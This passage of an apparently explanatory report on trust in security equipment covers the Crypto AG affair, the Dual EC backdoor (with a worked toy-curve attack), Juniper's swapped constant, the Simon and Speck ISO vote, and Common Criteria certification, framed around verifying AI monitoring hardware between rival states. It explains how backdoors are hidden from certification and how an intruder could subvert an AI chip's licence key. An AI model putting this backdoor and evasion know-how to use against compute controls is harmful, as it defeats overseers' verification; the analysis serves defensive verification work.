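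A foreign service that used a Swiss company in this way could be committing a crime unless Swiss intelligence took part. Swiss espionage law therefore protects a foreign customer only as long as Swiss intelligence stays out of the operation, and the customer cannot know whether it is involved.

The Bundesrat, the council of seven ministers that governs Switzerland, replied in May 2021. Its reply, *Fall Crypto AG* (2021), notes GPDel's finding that the service had acted lawfully. It agrees that the operation had produced useful intelligence and that the service should have informed its political superiors. GPDel had recommended that the defence ministry inform the Bundesrat whenever cooperation with a foreign service involves a Swiss company. The ministers accepted this only in part. They preferred a test based on political importance and planned to work out the criteria when they next revised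 the law or its ordinance.

A reporting rule may not help much against people determined to keep a secret. The service already had to report all its operations to the defence minister every year, and the Bundesrat acknowledges that Crypto AG never appeared in those reports.

The economic affairs office had meanwhile filed a criminal complaint about the company's exports, and police seized nearly 400 devices from its successors. Federal prosecutors closed the case in December 2020. They assumed that Crypto AG had exported machines with weaknesses that intelligence services could exploit, but they considered this part of a cooperation with a sufficient legal basis since 2002. The cooperation that made Switzerland jointly responsible therefore also helped end the case.

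The provisions that allow joint operations have not changed, and a revision that the government proposed in January 2026 would leave the articles on joint activities, commissioned collection and covert collection abroad as they are. Nationalrat's *Bundesgesetz über den Nachrichtendienst* (2026), a paper prepared for the lower house of parliament, compares the draft with the existing law. A minority of the house's security committee wanted to send the draft back, partly to separate counter-espionage from the intelligence service's other work. At present, the agency responsible for detecting a foreign service inside a Swiss company might also be that service's partner.

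### Why Swiss offices received sound machines

Every check that GPDel learned of indicated that Crypto AG had never supplied weak machines to the Swiss authorities. GPDel attributes this partly to the army's cryptologists, who could test what the government bought, and partly to the fact that Crypto AG developed and built its machines in Switzerland, which allowed officials to influence the designs.

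The CIA's 1960 agreement with Hagelin put no limits on sales to Switzerland, so the Swiss may also have received good machines because the Americans did not object. And it would have been risky to cheat the one customer that could visit the factory easily and send in the police. The evidence does not show how much each factor mattered.

Another Swiss manufacturer, which GPDel does not name, provides a better test of Swiss expertise. In the 2000s it emerged that the company had sold insecure devices to the federal administration, including the intelligence services, and to two large companies. Buying from a domestic company had not prevented this, but the defence ministry was able to close the gaps. GPDel reports that the Swiss found weaknesses in several types of device and fixed them on their own. Unlike Argentina and Egypt, they did not have to depend on the supplier for a replacement cipher.

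The cryptologists also had help that few other customers could get. They knew what to look for because they had the intelligence service's information about weak ciphers, which GPDel says contributed substantially to the security of Swiss equipment. The signals office had no such information when it examined the neighbouring state's machine in the early 1980s, and it could not reach a conclusion. The comparison is rough because the machines and the examiners' experience differed, but it suggests that in-house experts do much better when they know how a rigged device works. GPDel considers the ability to check one's own devices inseparable from the ability to break other people's.

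Based on this experience, GPDel recommended that the government buy no encryption from foreign suppliers, and that domestic suppliers be able to guarantee control over the security-relevant parts of development and production. The Bundesrat agreed to do this "as far as possible", but considered it largely realistic only for especially sensitive uses, such as the intelligence service and the diplomatic network. Officials used iPhones, whose maker they could not inspect, and all the encryption for the two lower levels of classified information came from abroad. Only one company under Swiss control still offered encryption products. It could go bankrupt, and a supply contract could not stop its owners from selling it to foreigners. Even a Swiss company might have branches in countries whose laws oblige it to cooperate with their authorities.

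### Did Switzerland break its neutrality?

The law of neutrality governs how a neutral state must behave when other states are at war. Oliver Diggelmann, a professor of international law in Zurich, thought Switzerland had violated it. Laurent Goetschel, a political scientist in Basel, thought this depended on what the Swiss authorities had known.

The Bundesrat denied any violation. It considered Article 9 of the 1907 Hague Convention, which requires a neutral state to apply any restrictions on matters such as arms exports and communications equally to both sides in a war. Switzerland had imposed none here, so the government concluded that the article did not apply. This answer is narrow because it leaves aside a neutral state's more general duty not to give military help to one side.

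Under Goetschel's test, it would be hard to say that Switzerland knowingly helped Britain against Argentina in the 1982 Falklands War, because the Swiss police had only an unproven allegation and the signals office was just beginning to examine a machine. From autumn 1993, however, the intelligence service did know, and it later worked with the Americans. The ministers' ignorance is a weak defence for that period, since international law generally treats the conduct of a state's agencies as the conduct of the state. But a violation would also require a particular war in which the weak machines helped one side, and GPDel's public report does not identify one. Diggelmann's conclusion is therefore plausible for the years after 1993 but unproven.

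The Bundesrat added that the affair had not damaged Switzerland's credibility, because hardly any foreign governments had reacted. Their silence is weak evidence that they still trusted Switzerland, since some may have had similar arrangements and others may not have wanted to publicize that someone had been reading their messages.

### From a neutral country to a trustworthy supplier

The Swiss intelligence service wanted to read foreign messages and used weaknesses in Swiss machines to do so, although customers could have expected a neutral country with few enemies to have little interest in spying on them. GPDel points out that Swiss law does not require the service to treat all foreign states alike. The government chooses its priority targets and its partners, so a country can stay out of military alliances and still favour one foreign intelligence service over others.

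The Swiss state also does not vouch for the equipment its companies export. In 2020, officials considered checking encryption devices before granting export licences to Crypto AG's successors. The government's cybersecurity delegate advised that this would take a lot of time and probably yield no reliable conclusions. The checks would also have required the army's cryptologists, who protected Swiss offices, and the defence ministry refused to lend them.

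A neutral address is evidence of honesty only if honest suppliers are more likely to have one than compromised suppliers are. GPDel's analysis suggests that they may not be, because a neutral reputation makes a company attractive to an intelligence service as cover. The reputation still has commercial value. The Russian security company Kaspersky, for example, later moved some of its data processing to Switzerland to reassure customers.

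The GPDel's advice to its own government makes no exception for suppliers in neutral countries. If other governments followed the same advice, none would buy encryption from Switzerland. The Bundesrat comes close to admitting this when it calls the Crypto AG case an example of the risks for states that have to buy such systems abroad.

If two rival states shared an AI monitoring device, at most one could have a domestic supplier, but both could have their own experts. The Swiss case suggests that those experts would need access to the design, knowledge of how others have rigged similar devices, and the right to repair a weakness without asking the supplier. That right is difficult to grant in a treaty, because each state would see a repair by the other's engineers as a chance to install a backdoor.

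## Dual EC: a backdoor in a published standard, and the later vote against NSA ciphers

Crypto AG's customers had to trust ciphers they could not fully examine, but the full design of Dual EC, a method for generating random numbers, was public. The NSA supplied it, and NIST, the US standards agency, published it in 2006. A year later, two Microsoft researchers announced that it could contain a backdoor. NIST kept it as an approved standard anyway, and dozens of commercial software libraries offered it when newspapers reported on leaked NSA documents in 2013.

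### How one number unlocks the generator

Encryption depends on keys that an attacker cannot guess, so computers need a steady supply of unpredictable numbers. Because physical processes produce these too slowly, a pseudorandom number generator stretches a short secret starting value into a long stream of random-looking output. It stores a secret internal number, called the state, and updates it for each new piece of output. Anyone who learns the state can calculate all later output.

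Computers send some of this output openly. For example, when a browser makes a secure connection to a website, the two exchange public random values to make the session unique. They then often use the same generators to produce secret keys. If a generator is sound, an eavesdropper can't work out the secret values from the public ones.

Dual EC does its calculations with points on an elliptic curve, which are pairs of numbers (x, y) that satisfy a particular equation. There is a rule for adding two points to get another point on the curve, and adding s copies of a point P gives the point sP. This is easy to compute, but on a large curve nobody knows a practical way to work back from sP to s.

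The standard fixes two points, P and Q. The generator multiplies P by its current state s and keeps the x-coordinate of the result as its new state, s' = x(sP). It then multiplies Q by the new state, takes the x-coordinate x(s'Q), drops the first 16 of its 256 bits and outputs the rest.

Someone who knows a number d such that P = dQ can use the output to reconstruct the point s'Q and then multiply it by d. This gives d(s'Q) = s'(dQ) = s'P, whose x-coordinate is the generator's next state.

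The attack also works on a tiny curve, y² = x³ + 2x + 2, where every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 17. Let Q be (5, 1) and the secret d be 3, which makes P = 3Q = (10, 6). To imitate the missing bits, this generator releases only the last digit of each x-coordinate. If its state is 6, then x(6Q) is 16, and it releases a 6. The attacker knows that the full number was either 6 or 16 and tries both:

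- If it was 16, multiplying the point by 3 gives an x-coordinate of 5. The next state would be 5, and since x(5Q) is 9, the generator would release a 9.
- If it was 6, the next state would be 16. Since x(16Q) is 10, the generator would release a 0.

The generator releases a 9, so the attacker now knows that its state is 5 and can predict all its later output. (Two points share each x-coordinate, but both lead to the same next state.)

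With the real curve, the 16 missing bits leave 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible x-coordinates. Only about half of them belong to points on the curve, so the attacker has to test roughly 32,768 candidates against the next piece of output. In *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (2014), Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues tried this on widely used software for secure web connections. They did not know d for the standard points, so they substituted points of their own. The attack on one library from the US security company RSA took under three seconds on a small cluster of computers. Other libraries revealed fewer bits at a time, so attacking them took an hour or more.

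### Through three standards bodies

The NSA first took Dual EC to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022) explains that this kept academic cryptographers away from the early drafts, because ANSI's high membership fees deter most universities and only national standards bodies can join ISO.

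By 2003 ISO had nearly settled on its own standard for random number generators, which did not include Dual EC, and 19 of the 24 voting countries had approved the draft. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, found that only the United States objected to the whole document. The United States supplied a 153-page replacement that included Dual EC and the points P and Q. ISO published a standard containing Dual EC in 2005, and NIST followed in June 2006. According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, none of the standards documents listed an author for Dual EC.

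In October 2004, NIST cryptographer John Kelsey asked where Q came from. Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop, replied that Q was essentially the public key for some random private key. Whoever held that private key could easily calculate d. Johnson added that Q could have been generated in a way that avoided this, but the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and did not allow him to discuss it publicly. Kelsey later wrote that he had not understood at the time why this mattered.

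In 2005 one of the Microsoft researchers, Niels Ferguson, reported the possible backdoor to ANSI. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and needed them to stay in the standard so that its existing devices could pass certification. It suggested that other users could generate their own points. NIST added instructions for doing so, but the standard also advised against it. Project Bullrun's *The basic back door* (2014) shows that another clause required any Dual EC implementation seeking certification under FIPS 140-2, the US government's security standard for cryptographic products, to use the NSA's points.

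Kostyuk and Landau note that NIST looked for evidence that someone had corrupted the algorithm and found none, when it should have asked whether someone could have. A competently hidden backdoor will pass the test NIST used. *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (Kelsey, 2015), NIST's own account of the affair, says that the agency relied on the NSA for elliptic-curve expertise it lacked.

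Two employees of Certicom, a Canadian company, had also found the backdoor. In January 2005 they filed a patent application that described it and ways to give law enforcement access through it. The application went online in July 2006, a month after NIST published its standard, but almost nobody noticed it until 2013. One of the inventors, Daniel Brown, said he had expected the later publicity about the backdoor to make NIST withdraw the points. But when Ferguson and his colleague Dan Shumow presented the attack at a large conference in 2007, NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone possessed the secret numbers.

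### What the leaks added

On 5 September 2013, the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents described a $250-million-a-year programme that made commercial products easier to spy on, partly by influencing standards. The Times reported that NSA memos seemed to confirm that the agency had engineered a weakness in a 2006 NIST standard. It also reported that the agency had called its efforts to get the standard adopted "a challenge in finesse". The article did not name Dual EC, but Dual EC is the only algorithm in that standard that fits the description.

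That December, *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* (Menn, 2013) reported that the NSA had arranged a secret $10 million contract with RSA to make Dual EC the default generator in BSAFE, a toolkit that other companies built into their products. The Lincoln Daily News version of the story adds that RSA adopted Dual EC before NIST approved it, and that the NSA then cited the generator's early use within the government to argue for approval. RSA denied having agreed to include a generator it knew was flawed. In a statement quoted in Schneier's *NSA Spying*, the company said it had chosen Dual EC in 2004, when the NSA had a trusted role in strengthening encryption. RSA may well have been deceived, but it could still have been paid.

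Five days after the first reports, NIST reopened the standard for public comment and soon advised everyone to stop using Dual EC. NIST (2014) removed it from the draft of a revised standard, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence. NIST (2015) made the removal final. ISO also withdrew its endorsement.

The mathematics shows that anyone who knows d can predict the generator's output and that whoever chose the points could easily have known d, but not that anyone kept it. Nobody has published d for the standard points, and the points look the same whether or not someone kept it.

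The case that the NSA kept d rests on its conduct. The agency paid RSA to make Dual EC the default and told Johnson to keep quiet about a safer way to generate Q. Both actions are hard to reconcile with the innocent explanation that Richard George, a former technical director of the NSA's defensive arm, gave in 2014. He said the agency wanted Dual EC for its own devices, expected nobody else to use something so slow, and was happy for others to choose their own points. Bernstein and colleagues also point to a 2008 proposal, co-written by an NSA employee, for web connections to reveal more random data. The proposal had no convincing security purpose, but it would have cut the work of a typical attack by a factor of about 65,000. Together with the leaked memos, this conduct makes it very likely that the NSA built the backdoor deliberately and could use it.

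### Juniper's firewalls

Juniper Networks, a US company, sold firewalls that also encrypted traffic between offices. In 2008 it added Dual EC to ScreenOS, the software that ran the firewalls. After the 2013 reports, Juniper told customers that they should be safe because it had generated its own Q and because it passed the output of Dual EC through a second generator, X9.31, before using it. X9.31 should have hidden the raw output that the attack needs.

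A vendor's own Q protects customers only if nobody knows the matching d, and Juniper has never explained how it made its Q. The second generator, X9.31, never ran. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reconstructed the program from the software on the devices. X9.31 was supposed to fill a 32-byte block, eight bytes at a time, until a counter passed 31. But the routine that ran just before it used the same counter and left it at 32, so the program skipped X9.31 and sent out the raw Dual EC output still in the block. Several experienced researchers who expected to find a mistake in this code missed it until someone else pointed it out.

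Other changes in the same 2008 release helped an attacker. Juniper lengthened the public random values in its connections from 20 bytes to 32, and an attack needs about 26. It also began generating many of these values in advance, so they usually came out of the generator before the secret keys for the same connection. This often let an attacker decrypt a connection using only that connection's traffic. Each change could have an innocent explanation, and the researchers could not determine why Juniper's engineers made them. To test the attack, the researchers bought a Juniper device, installed a Q whose d they knew, and decrypted the device's connections from recorded traffic.

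In 2012 an intruder got into Juniper's source code and replaced the company's Q with a different one. Juniper shipped the altered software for more than three years, so the Q it described in its 2013 reassurances was no longer the one in its newest products. Juniper discovered the change in December 2015 and at first only restored its old Q. It promised to remove Dual EC after the press covered the researchers' findings.

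Before the break-in, only someone who knew d for Juniper's Q could have exploited the weakness, and there may have been no such person. Afterwards, presumably only the intruder could. Because the weakness was already there, the intruder only had to replace Q and did not need to write a hidden program. The output still looked random, so testing it would not have revealed the change.

The NSA calls access that only it can use "NOBUS", for "nobody but us". The Juniper case shows that such access may not stay exclusive, because anyone who can alter the device may be able to take over the access. An AI chip that needs signed licences to run would be somewhat harder to take over quietly. If an intruder replaced the key that the chip uses to check signatures, genuine licences would stop working and the owner would notice. An intruder could avoid this by adding a second valid key, because genuine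 licences would keep working.

Product certification caught none of this. ScreenOS held a FIPS certificate with X9.31 as its generator, but the laboratory did not notice that X9.31 never ran. Laboratories also test a generator by feeding it set inputs and comparing its output with the expected answers. A correct implementation of Dual EC passes that test with the backdoor intact, and the intruder at Juniper updated the expected answer to match the new Q. Certification did not guarantee that the software worked, either. Checkoway and colleagues found that the certified version of OpenSSL, a widely used free encryption library, failed its own self-test whenever Dual EC was switched on.

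### Proving that nobody kept the key

A designer can show that they do not know d by publishing a piece of text, hashing it and using the result as the x-coordinate of Q. Anyone can repeat the calculation. To cheat, the designer would have to start with a Q whose d they knew and then find a text that hashes to its x-coordinate, which a good hash function makes infeasible. They must also choose P by hashing or fix it beforehand, because otherwise they could pick a d and set P = dQ afterwards.

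Certicom's patent application described this method in 2005, and it is probably the idea that the NSA would not let Johnson discuss. Kelsey says that NIST's standards included a way to prove ignorance of the backdoor, but that nobody seems to have used it.

These verifiably chosen constants also have a weakness, because the designer still picks the text. Suppose an agency secretly knows how to break one in a million possible values of a constant. If it tries a million texts, it has about a 63% chance of finding one that produces a weak value, and it can then publish that text as though it were arbitrary. *Standardization for the black hat* (Bernstein, 2016) presents work on this kind of manipulation as advice for a saboteur. The manipulation is a danger where some constants are weaker than others and only the designer can tell which. It would not have revealed d for Dual EC, because trying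 more texts does not make it easier to calculate d from Q.

Two rival states could reduce this danger by each contributing half of the text. They would first exchange hashes of their halves, so that neither could adjust its own after seeing the other's. They would still need to check that every device contains the agreed constant, which Juniper failed to do with its own products for three years.

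### The vote on Simon and Speck

In 2013 the NSA published Simon and Speck, two ciphers it had designed for small devices with little computing power. NIST was by then encouraging the agency to take its algorithms to outside conferences and standards organisations, and in 2014 the United States proposed the ciphers to ISO. An ISO standard also has commercial value. Ashur and Luykx note in *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck* that world trade rules favour regulations based on international standards, which makes it harder for a country to ban products that use an approved cipher.

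Delegates from several US allies, including Germany, Japan and Israel, suspected that the NSA knew how to break the ciphers. *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight* (Menn, 2017) quotes the Israeli delegate Orr Dunkelman as saying, "I don't trust the designers." Even Chris Mitchell, a British delegate who supported the ciphers because nobody had broken them, said trust in US government participants was now "non-existent".

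Cipher designers usually publish a rationale that explains their choices and lists the attacks they tried. The NSA did not publish one until 2017, and critics complained that it mostly repeated what outsiders had already found. Both ciphers scramble data by repeating a simple operation for many rounds, and the safety margin is the share of rounds that the best known attack cannot reach. The NSA put the margins at around 30% on average and always above 25%. Using figures from the same document, the critics calculated a margin of no more than about 18% for any version of Speck. The NSA replied that the critics had misread the document. NSA representatives refused to say whether the agency knew of any unpublished attacks.

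ISO aims for consensus, but where this is in doubt, a two-thirds majority of the countries voting for or against can be enough. The ciphers went through three national ballots:

| Ballot | For | Against | Share in favour | Votes needed for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65% | 16 |
| August 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68% | 15 |
| Early 2018 | 14 | 8 | 64% | 15 |

A single vote decided each ballot, even though the NSA had dropped the smaller and weaker versions of its ciphers by the second ballot. At a meeting in Wuhan in April 2018, eight countries voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue and four abstained. The working group said the ciphers did not have the level of confidence a standard requires, but that it was not judging their security.

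The NSA defended the ciphers that August in its *SIMON and SPECK Information Paper*. It cited more than 70 outside analyses that supported its view that they were secure, and stated that it knew of no technique that would allow it or anyone else to exploit them. This was close to the assurance that its representatives had refused to give before the vote. The paper also says that the proposal had won a solid majority each time but fell short of an "effective 75%" threshold. It does not explain why this threshold is higher than two-thirds.

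The 70 analyses are good evidence against a weakness that academic researchers could find, but they don't rule out one that only the NSA knew about. But a backdoor with a secret key, like the one in Dual EC, is unlikely. Ashur and Luykx point out that it would turn the cipher into a form of public-key encryption, which would be very difficult to hide in operations as simple as those of Simon and Speck. ISO may therefore have rejected two sound ciphers. This probably did little harm, because ISO had already approved other ciphers for small devices.

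The delegates were reacting to the NSA's behaviour as well as its nationality. One delegate, Tomer Ashur, was asked why they had accepted Russian and Chinese algorithms. In comments published by Tech Monitor, he said the NSA had been "outrageously adversarial", would not justify some of Simon's constants, and had attacked its critics as incompetent. A state that supplied AI monitoring equipment might see even good equipment rejected if it kept the reasons for its design secret.

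NIST recovered much better than the NSA. It promised to identify every NSA contribution, answer public comments openly and hire more cryptographers. Kelsey warned, however, that new procedures would not be enough without independent expertise and a change of culture. Kostyuk and Landau found that by 2022 NIST had largely regained researchers' trust and was again leading work on international encryption standards. They also found that no other organisation could take its place, so some governments may have kept using its standards for lack of an alternative.

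## Common Criteria: how governments recognise each other's certificates, and where they refuse

A government that accepts a foreign security certificate trusts another country's examiners, much as adopting Simon and Speck would have meant trusting another country's designers, which the delegates declined to do. By August 2025, 36 countries, not including China or Russia, had agreed to accept such certificates under the Common Criteria, the standard that two states might use to certify an AI data-centre gateway. The agreement covers only fairly shallow examinations, and a member can decline a certificate for equipment that protects classified information.

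### One product's route to a certificate

A company that wants to sell a firewall to a foreign ministry first writes a security target, which describes the product, the threats it resists, the functions that resist them and the precautions the buyer must take. A laboratory then examines the product against this document, so nobody checks the features the company leaves out.

A target can be very narrow. The firewall program OPNsense, which holds a Spanish certificate, can also run private network connections and detect intrusions, but its target covers only filtering traffic and managing the filtering rules. Spain seems to have used a lighter national method to certify it, but that method relies on the same kind of document. Infrastructure and Application Security's *What does hardware certification in EU mean?* (2026), an informal post about Spanish certificates, notes that the target also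 assumes that the buyer protects the product from physical attack. That assumption is reasonable for a ministry's own firewall but would be useless for an AI data-centre gateway, because the gateway sits in the building of the party with the strongest reason to open it.

Buyers cannot easily compare products if every maker writes its own requirements. A protection profile is a shared list of requirements for one type of product, which makers copy into their security targets. The network device requirements mentioned earlier are a collaborative protection profile, meaning that an international group wrote them and the member governments endorsed them.

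The company also has to choose an assurance level, which determines how deeply the laboratory looks. ISO (2024) devotes a separate part of the standard to these levels. There are seven, and each includes the work of the levels below it:

| Level | What the examination adds | Attacker the laboratory imitates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manuals, a basic description of the interfaces, some independent tests | Basic |
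| 2 | An outline of the design, the maker's own test results, delivery procedures | Basic |
| 3 | Security at the maker's development site, more thorough testing | Basic |
| 4 | The detailed design and a sample of the source code or circuit plans | Slightly above basic |
| 5 | A design description in a structured notation | Moderate |
| 6 | A mathematical model of the security rules, and a complete match between the design and the code | High |
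| 7 | A mathematical description of the design, and a repeat of all the maker's tests | High |

A plus sign after the level means the company has added individual checks, often from a higher level. The laboratory rates an attack by the time, skill, equipment, access and inside knowledge it requires. This rating makes sense for attackers who have to find a weakness, but it is of little use for judging the threat from someone who deliberately put one in the product.

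A higher level means more work for the examiners, but not necessarily a safer product. Very simple devices, such as data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction, can reach level 7. Hardly anyone attempts level 7 for a complicated product, because describing the whole design mathematically would be enormously expensive. A gateway that only hashes traffic might be simple enough for a high level, but a general-purpose AI chip almost certainly isn't.

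The company then hires a laboratory that the national authorities have licensed. The company normally pays, so the laboratory's future contracts depend on the firms it judges. The certification body is supposed to counter this pressure. Its officials follow the evaluation and decide whether to issue a certificate. Since 2019, certificates have normally stayed on the international list for five years.

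Those officials may work for an intelligence agency. The NSA runs the US scheme, and Spain's certification body belongs to the country's intelligence service, the CNI. This gives the schemes access to people who know how attackers work, but a foreign buyer may be relying on an agency with an interest in reading the buyer's messages.

### What the members promised one another

Governments recognise each other's certificates under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. The signatories of its original text, Common Criteria (2000), included representatives of the NSA and of the Australian, Canadian and British agencies that intercepted foreign communications. Members may issue certificates, accept other members' certificates, or both. A country that only accepts certificates does not need its own laboratories or experts.

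Common Criteria's member list has 18 countries that issue certificates, including the United States, Germany, India, Japan and Qatar. Another 18 only accept them, including Israel, Pakistan and Ukraine. Common Criteria's *News and Events* reports that Cyprus became the 36th member in August 2025. According to ICCC's *Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) New Member Signing Ceremony*, new countries were due to join on 29 September 2026, so the number may have risen since.

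China and Russia can use the standard without joining the recognition arrangement, since anyone can buy it from ISO. CCUF's *Who recognizes CC certificates?*, a guide from an association of Common Criteria users, mentions China as a country that may do this. Both countries have published national versions of the standard. A Chinese laboratory could evaluate a gateway in much the same way as a German one, but no member of the arrangement would have promised to accept the result.

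The United Kingdom stopped issuing certificates in 2019 but still accepts them from other members. Its cybersecurity agency said that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant and that few British companies wanted it. The government relied on a dedicated inspection centre for Huawei's telecoms equipment, which worried it much more.

Every existing member must consent before a new certification body can issue recognised certificates. Experts from other members watch the new body certify a product, a step called shadow certification. Members then reassess one another's certification bodies about every five years. China could therefore become an issuing member only if the United States agreed and China let foreign officials observe its evaluations.

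The assessors check whether the certification body applies the criteria properly, treats companies impartially and protects their secrets. They do not repeat its past evaluations, so a body that did honest work on hundreds of products but deliberately ignored one weakness would probably pass.

Members may also decline a certificate if accepting it would conflict with national or international law, or if the product will protect classified information. When two members cannot settle a disagreement, either can stop recognising the disputed certificates after notifying the others. The arrangement creates no legal obligations, and it states that neither a certificate nor its recognition is an endorsement or a guarantee. Governments are expected to make separate agreements for some sensitive systems.

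Equipment for monitoring frontier AI would almost certainly be sensitive in this sense. A gateway handles a data centre's decrypted traffic, some of which might be military. Two members could therefore refuse each other's certificates for the gateway without violating the arrangement.

### Why recognition shrank in 2014

Members originally recognised certificates up to level 4, but the revised arrangement, which took effect in September 2014, lowered the general limit to level 2. A certificate can still be recognised above level 2 if the product follows a collaborative protection profile, which may include checks from levels 3 and 4. According to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, published by Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI, other members treat the parts of a certificate above the limit as if they were at the limit. A German certificate at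 level 5 might therefore count as level 2 in Japan.

The main reason was that the results were hard to compare. The 2000 text had already acknowledged that no written criteria could cover every case and that evaluators would have to use professional judgement. At level 4, they decide which parts of the source code to read and which attacks to try. Two laboratories could do very different amounts of work for the same certificate, and a foreign government that saw only the published report would struggle to see the difference.

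A collaborative profile replaces some of this judgement with tests the members have agreed in advance for a type of product. In 2012 the committee that runs the arrangement said it wanted evaluations to be comparable and repeatable without making products much more expensive or delaying their sale. Governments also wanted faster evaluations because they had found that certificates could arrive after the products they covered were out of date.

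The change makes sense for catching ordinary mistakes. It is less suited to detecting sabotage, because a malicious designer can read the agreed tests and keep a hidden function inactive during them. Two rival states could write a collaborative profile for an AI gateway, but they would also want their experts to improvise tests beyond those in the profile.

### Deeper recognition inside Europe

European governments have a more ambitious agreement among themselves. SOG-IS's *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Information Technology Security Evaluation Certificates* (2010) covers levels 1 to 4 for all products and higher levels for a few agreed types, such as smart cards. Only government organisations from the European Union and its close trading partners in EFTA, such as Norway, could join. To be recognised at the higher levels, a certification body had to show that it had the additional skills.

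SOG-IS also had stricter rules on who could certify. The international arrangement of 2000 accepted that non-governmental certification bodies could be trustworthy. SOG-IS excluded purely commercial ones because it required "mutual trust and understanding between governmental organisations". It also banned contractors from carrying out the peer assessments. SOG-IS had fewer members, who knew one another well, and they were willing to recognise much deeper examinations.

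The EU has since turned this into law. Its Common Criteria scheme, the EUCC, came into use in February 2025, and a year later it replaced the national schemes for the products it covers. It has two levels, "substantial" and "high", and the high level requires the laboratory to imitate an attacker with at least slightly more than basic skill. Private certification bodies can issue certificates at the substantial level, while national authorities issue or closely control those at the high level. EU countries must recognise the certificates, whereas SOG-IS members had only planned to. But each country remains responsible for its own national security, so it can still demand more for military or intelligence systems.

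European and American certificates can look very different. sec-certs' *Common Criteria*, a searchable collection of almost 7,000 certificates, lists two from 1 June 2026. France certified software for identity cards at level 4+ for five years, and the United States certified a Juniper network switch at level 1 for two years. The gap reflects policy more than the quality of the switch, because the US scheme bases its evaluations on protection profiles with their own detailed tests and no longer puts much weight on the general levels.

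### China's demand for encryption secrets

In 2008 China announced that 13 types of security product, including smart cards, secure routers and database security systems, would need a Chinese certificate. Makers would have to disclose their encryption codes and other trade secrets to government panels. Trade groups said these panels included employees of rival Chinese companies, according to *US, Europe press China to drop tech security rule* (McDonald, 2010). Some countries prohibited banks and other customers from buying security products whose encryption details Chinese regulators had seen.

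The rules were originally due to apply to all sales in China from 2009. After complaints from the United States, China postponed them by a year and limited them to government purchases. Days before the new deadline of 1 May 2010, the United States and the EU were still asking China to drop or delay them. China said it needed the disclosures for national security and that the rules were also meant to develop its own industry. In 2008, the head of a state-sanctioned business group had said the rules would shield Chinese suppliers from foreign companies, which held 70% of the market.

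The United States and the EU argued that no other country made such a demand. This was true of the panels, but Common Criteria laboratories also read source code at level 4 and above. However, a company seeking a Common Criteria certificate could choose a laboratory in any issuing country and expect it to keep the code confidential, while in China it had to give the code to the government, which might pass it to competitors or use it to break the encryption.

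China also had a legitimate worry, because foreign companies supplied most of its security products. It had no reason to accept certificates from an arrangement in which the NSA represented the United States. The Swiss parliamentary inquiry into Crypto AG later showed a similar concern when it advised the Swiss government to insist on control over the development of its encryption equipment. But China combined inspection with industrial policy, which made it hard for foreign companies to believe that security was the reason for the inspections.

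China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, still requires critical network equipment and specialised security products to pass certification or testing by a qualified institution before sale.

### Huawei: certified in Spain, restricted elsewhere

In April 2026 Spanish media reported that the CNI had certified products from the Chinese company Huawei for use in critical sectors such as defence. Social media users soon claimed that Spain had proved Huawei devices secure. Infrastructure and Application Security responded that each certificate covers only a particular model, firmware version and configuration, so it does not cover other Huawei products or later updates.

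The post goes too far in suggesting that a certificate can prove the tested version has no backdoor. As the earlier cases show, laboratories can miss a weakness deliberately designed to look normal. Spain did gain access to technical information from Huawei and a documented search for weaknesses, which are useful even to a buyer who still distrusts the company.

The United States restricts Huawei without relying on an evaluation of each product. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, bars the sale of equipment from a list of companies, including Huawei, because of national security concerns. In June 2026, the FCC banned imports of more equipment from Huawei and other Chinese makers. In July, it voted to bar devices that contain key hardware from companies the government considers a risk.

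Spain's certificates and the US restrictions are consistent. The US government is worried about what the Chinese authorities could make the company do later, and a laboratory could not settle that even with a perfect evaluation of the product's current firmware.

The EU may move closer to the American approach. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed revising the Cybersecurity Act, the 2019 law behind the EUCC. The revision would let the EU identify countries that pose cybersecurity concerns and restrict high-risk suppliers based there, including by removing the suppliers' equipment from important parts of mobile networks. A Huawei product could then meet every technical requirement for a European certificate and still be barred from those parts of the network.

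### Excluding laboratories by owner and location

In 2025 the FCC began extending its restrictions from suppliers to the laboratories that test their products. Phones, cameras, computers and other electronic devices need FCC authorisation before sale in the United States. The laboratories mainly measure radio signals, for example to check that a device does not interfere with others or expose its user to too much radiation. They also see confidential product information, often months before a device goes on sale, although their tests are not Common Criteria evaluations.

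The FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2025) bars laboratories and certification bodies in any country if a "prohibited entity" owns or controls them. Prohibited entities include governments that the US Commerce Department calls foreign adversaries, China among them, and companies on several US sanctions and trade lists. A stake of 10% counts as ownership. Laboratories must declare that they have no such owner and report every stake of 5% or more. Those that give false information lose their recognition.

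The FCC began its first proceedings against laboratories in September 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Withdraws Four Product Test Lab Approvals Citing Control by ‘Foreign Adversary’* (2026) reports that four laboratories in mainland China lost their recognition in February 2026, including one that belonged to CAICT, a Chinese government research institute. By 30 April, the FCC had withdrawn or refused recognition, or begun to withdraw it, in 23 cases (FCC, 2026). That day it created a fast-track review for devices tested in the United States or in countries that have a suitable recognition or trade agreement with it.

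On 29 October 2026 the FCC voted to bar every laboratory in China, whoever owns it, from testing US electronics. The Express Tribune's *FCC votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026) reports that the rule covers countries that do not give US laboratories the same treatment in return. It is due to take effect in December 2028. The FCC's chair, Brendan Carr, said that laboratories in China tested 82% of electronic devices in 2025 and US laboratories about 4%.

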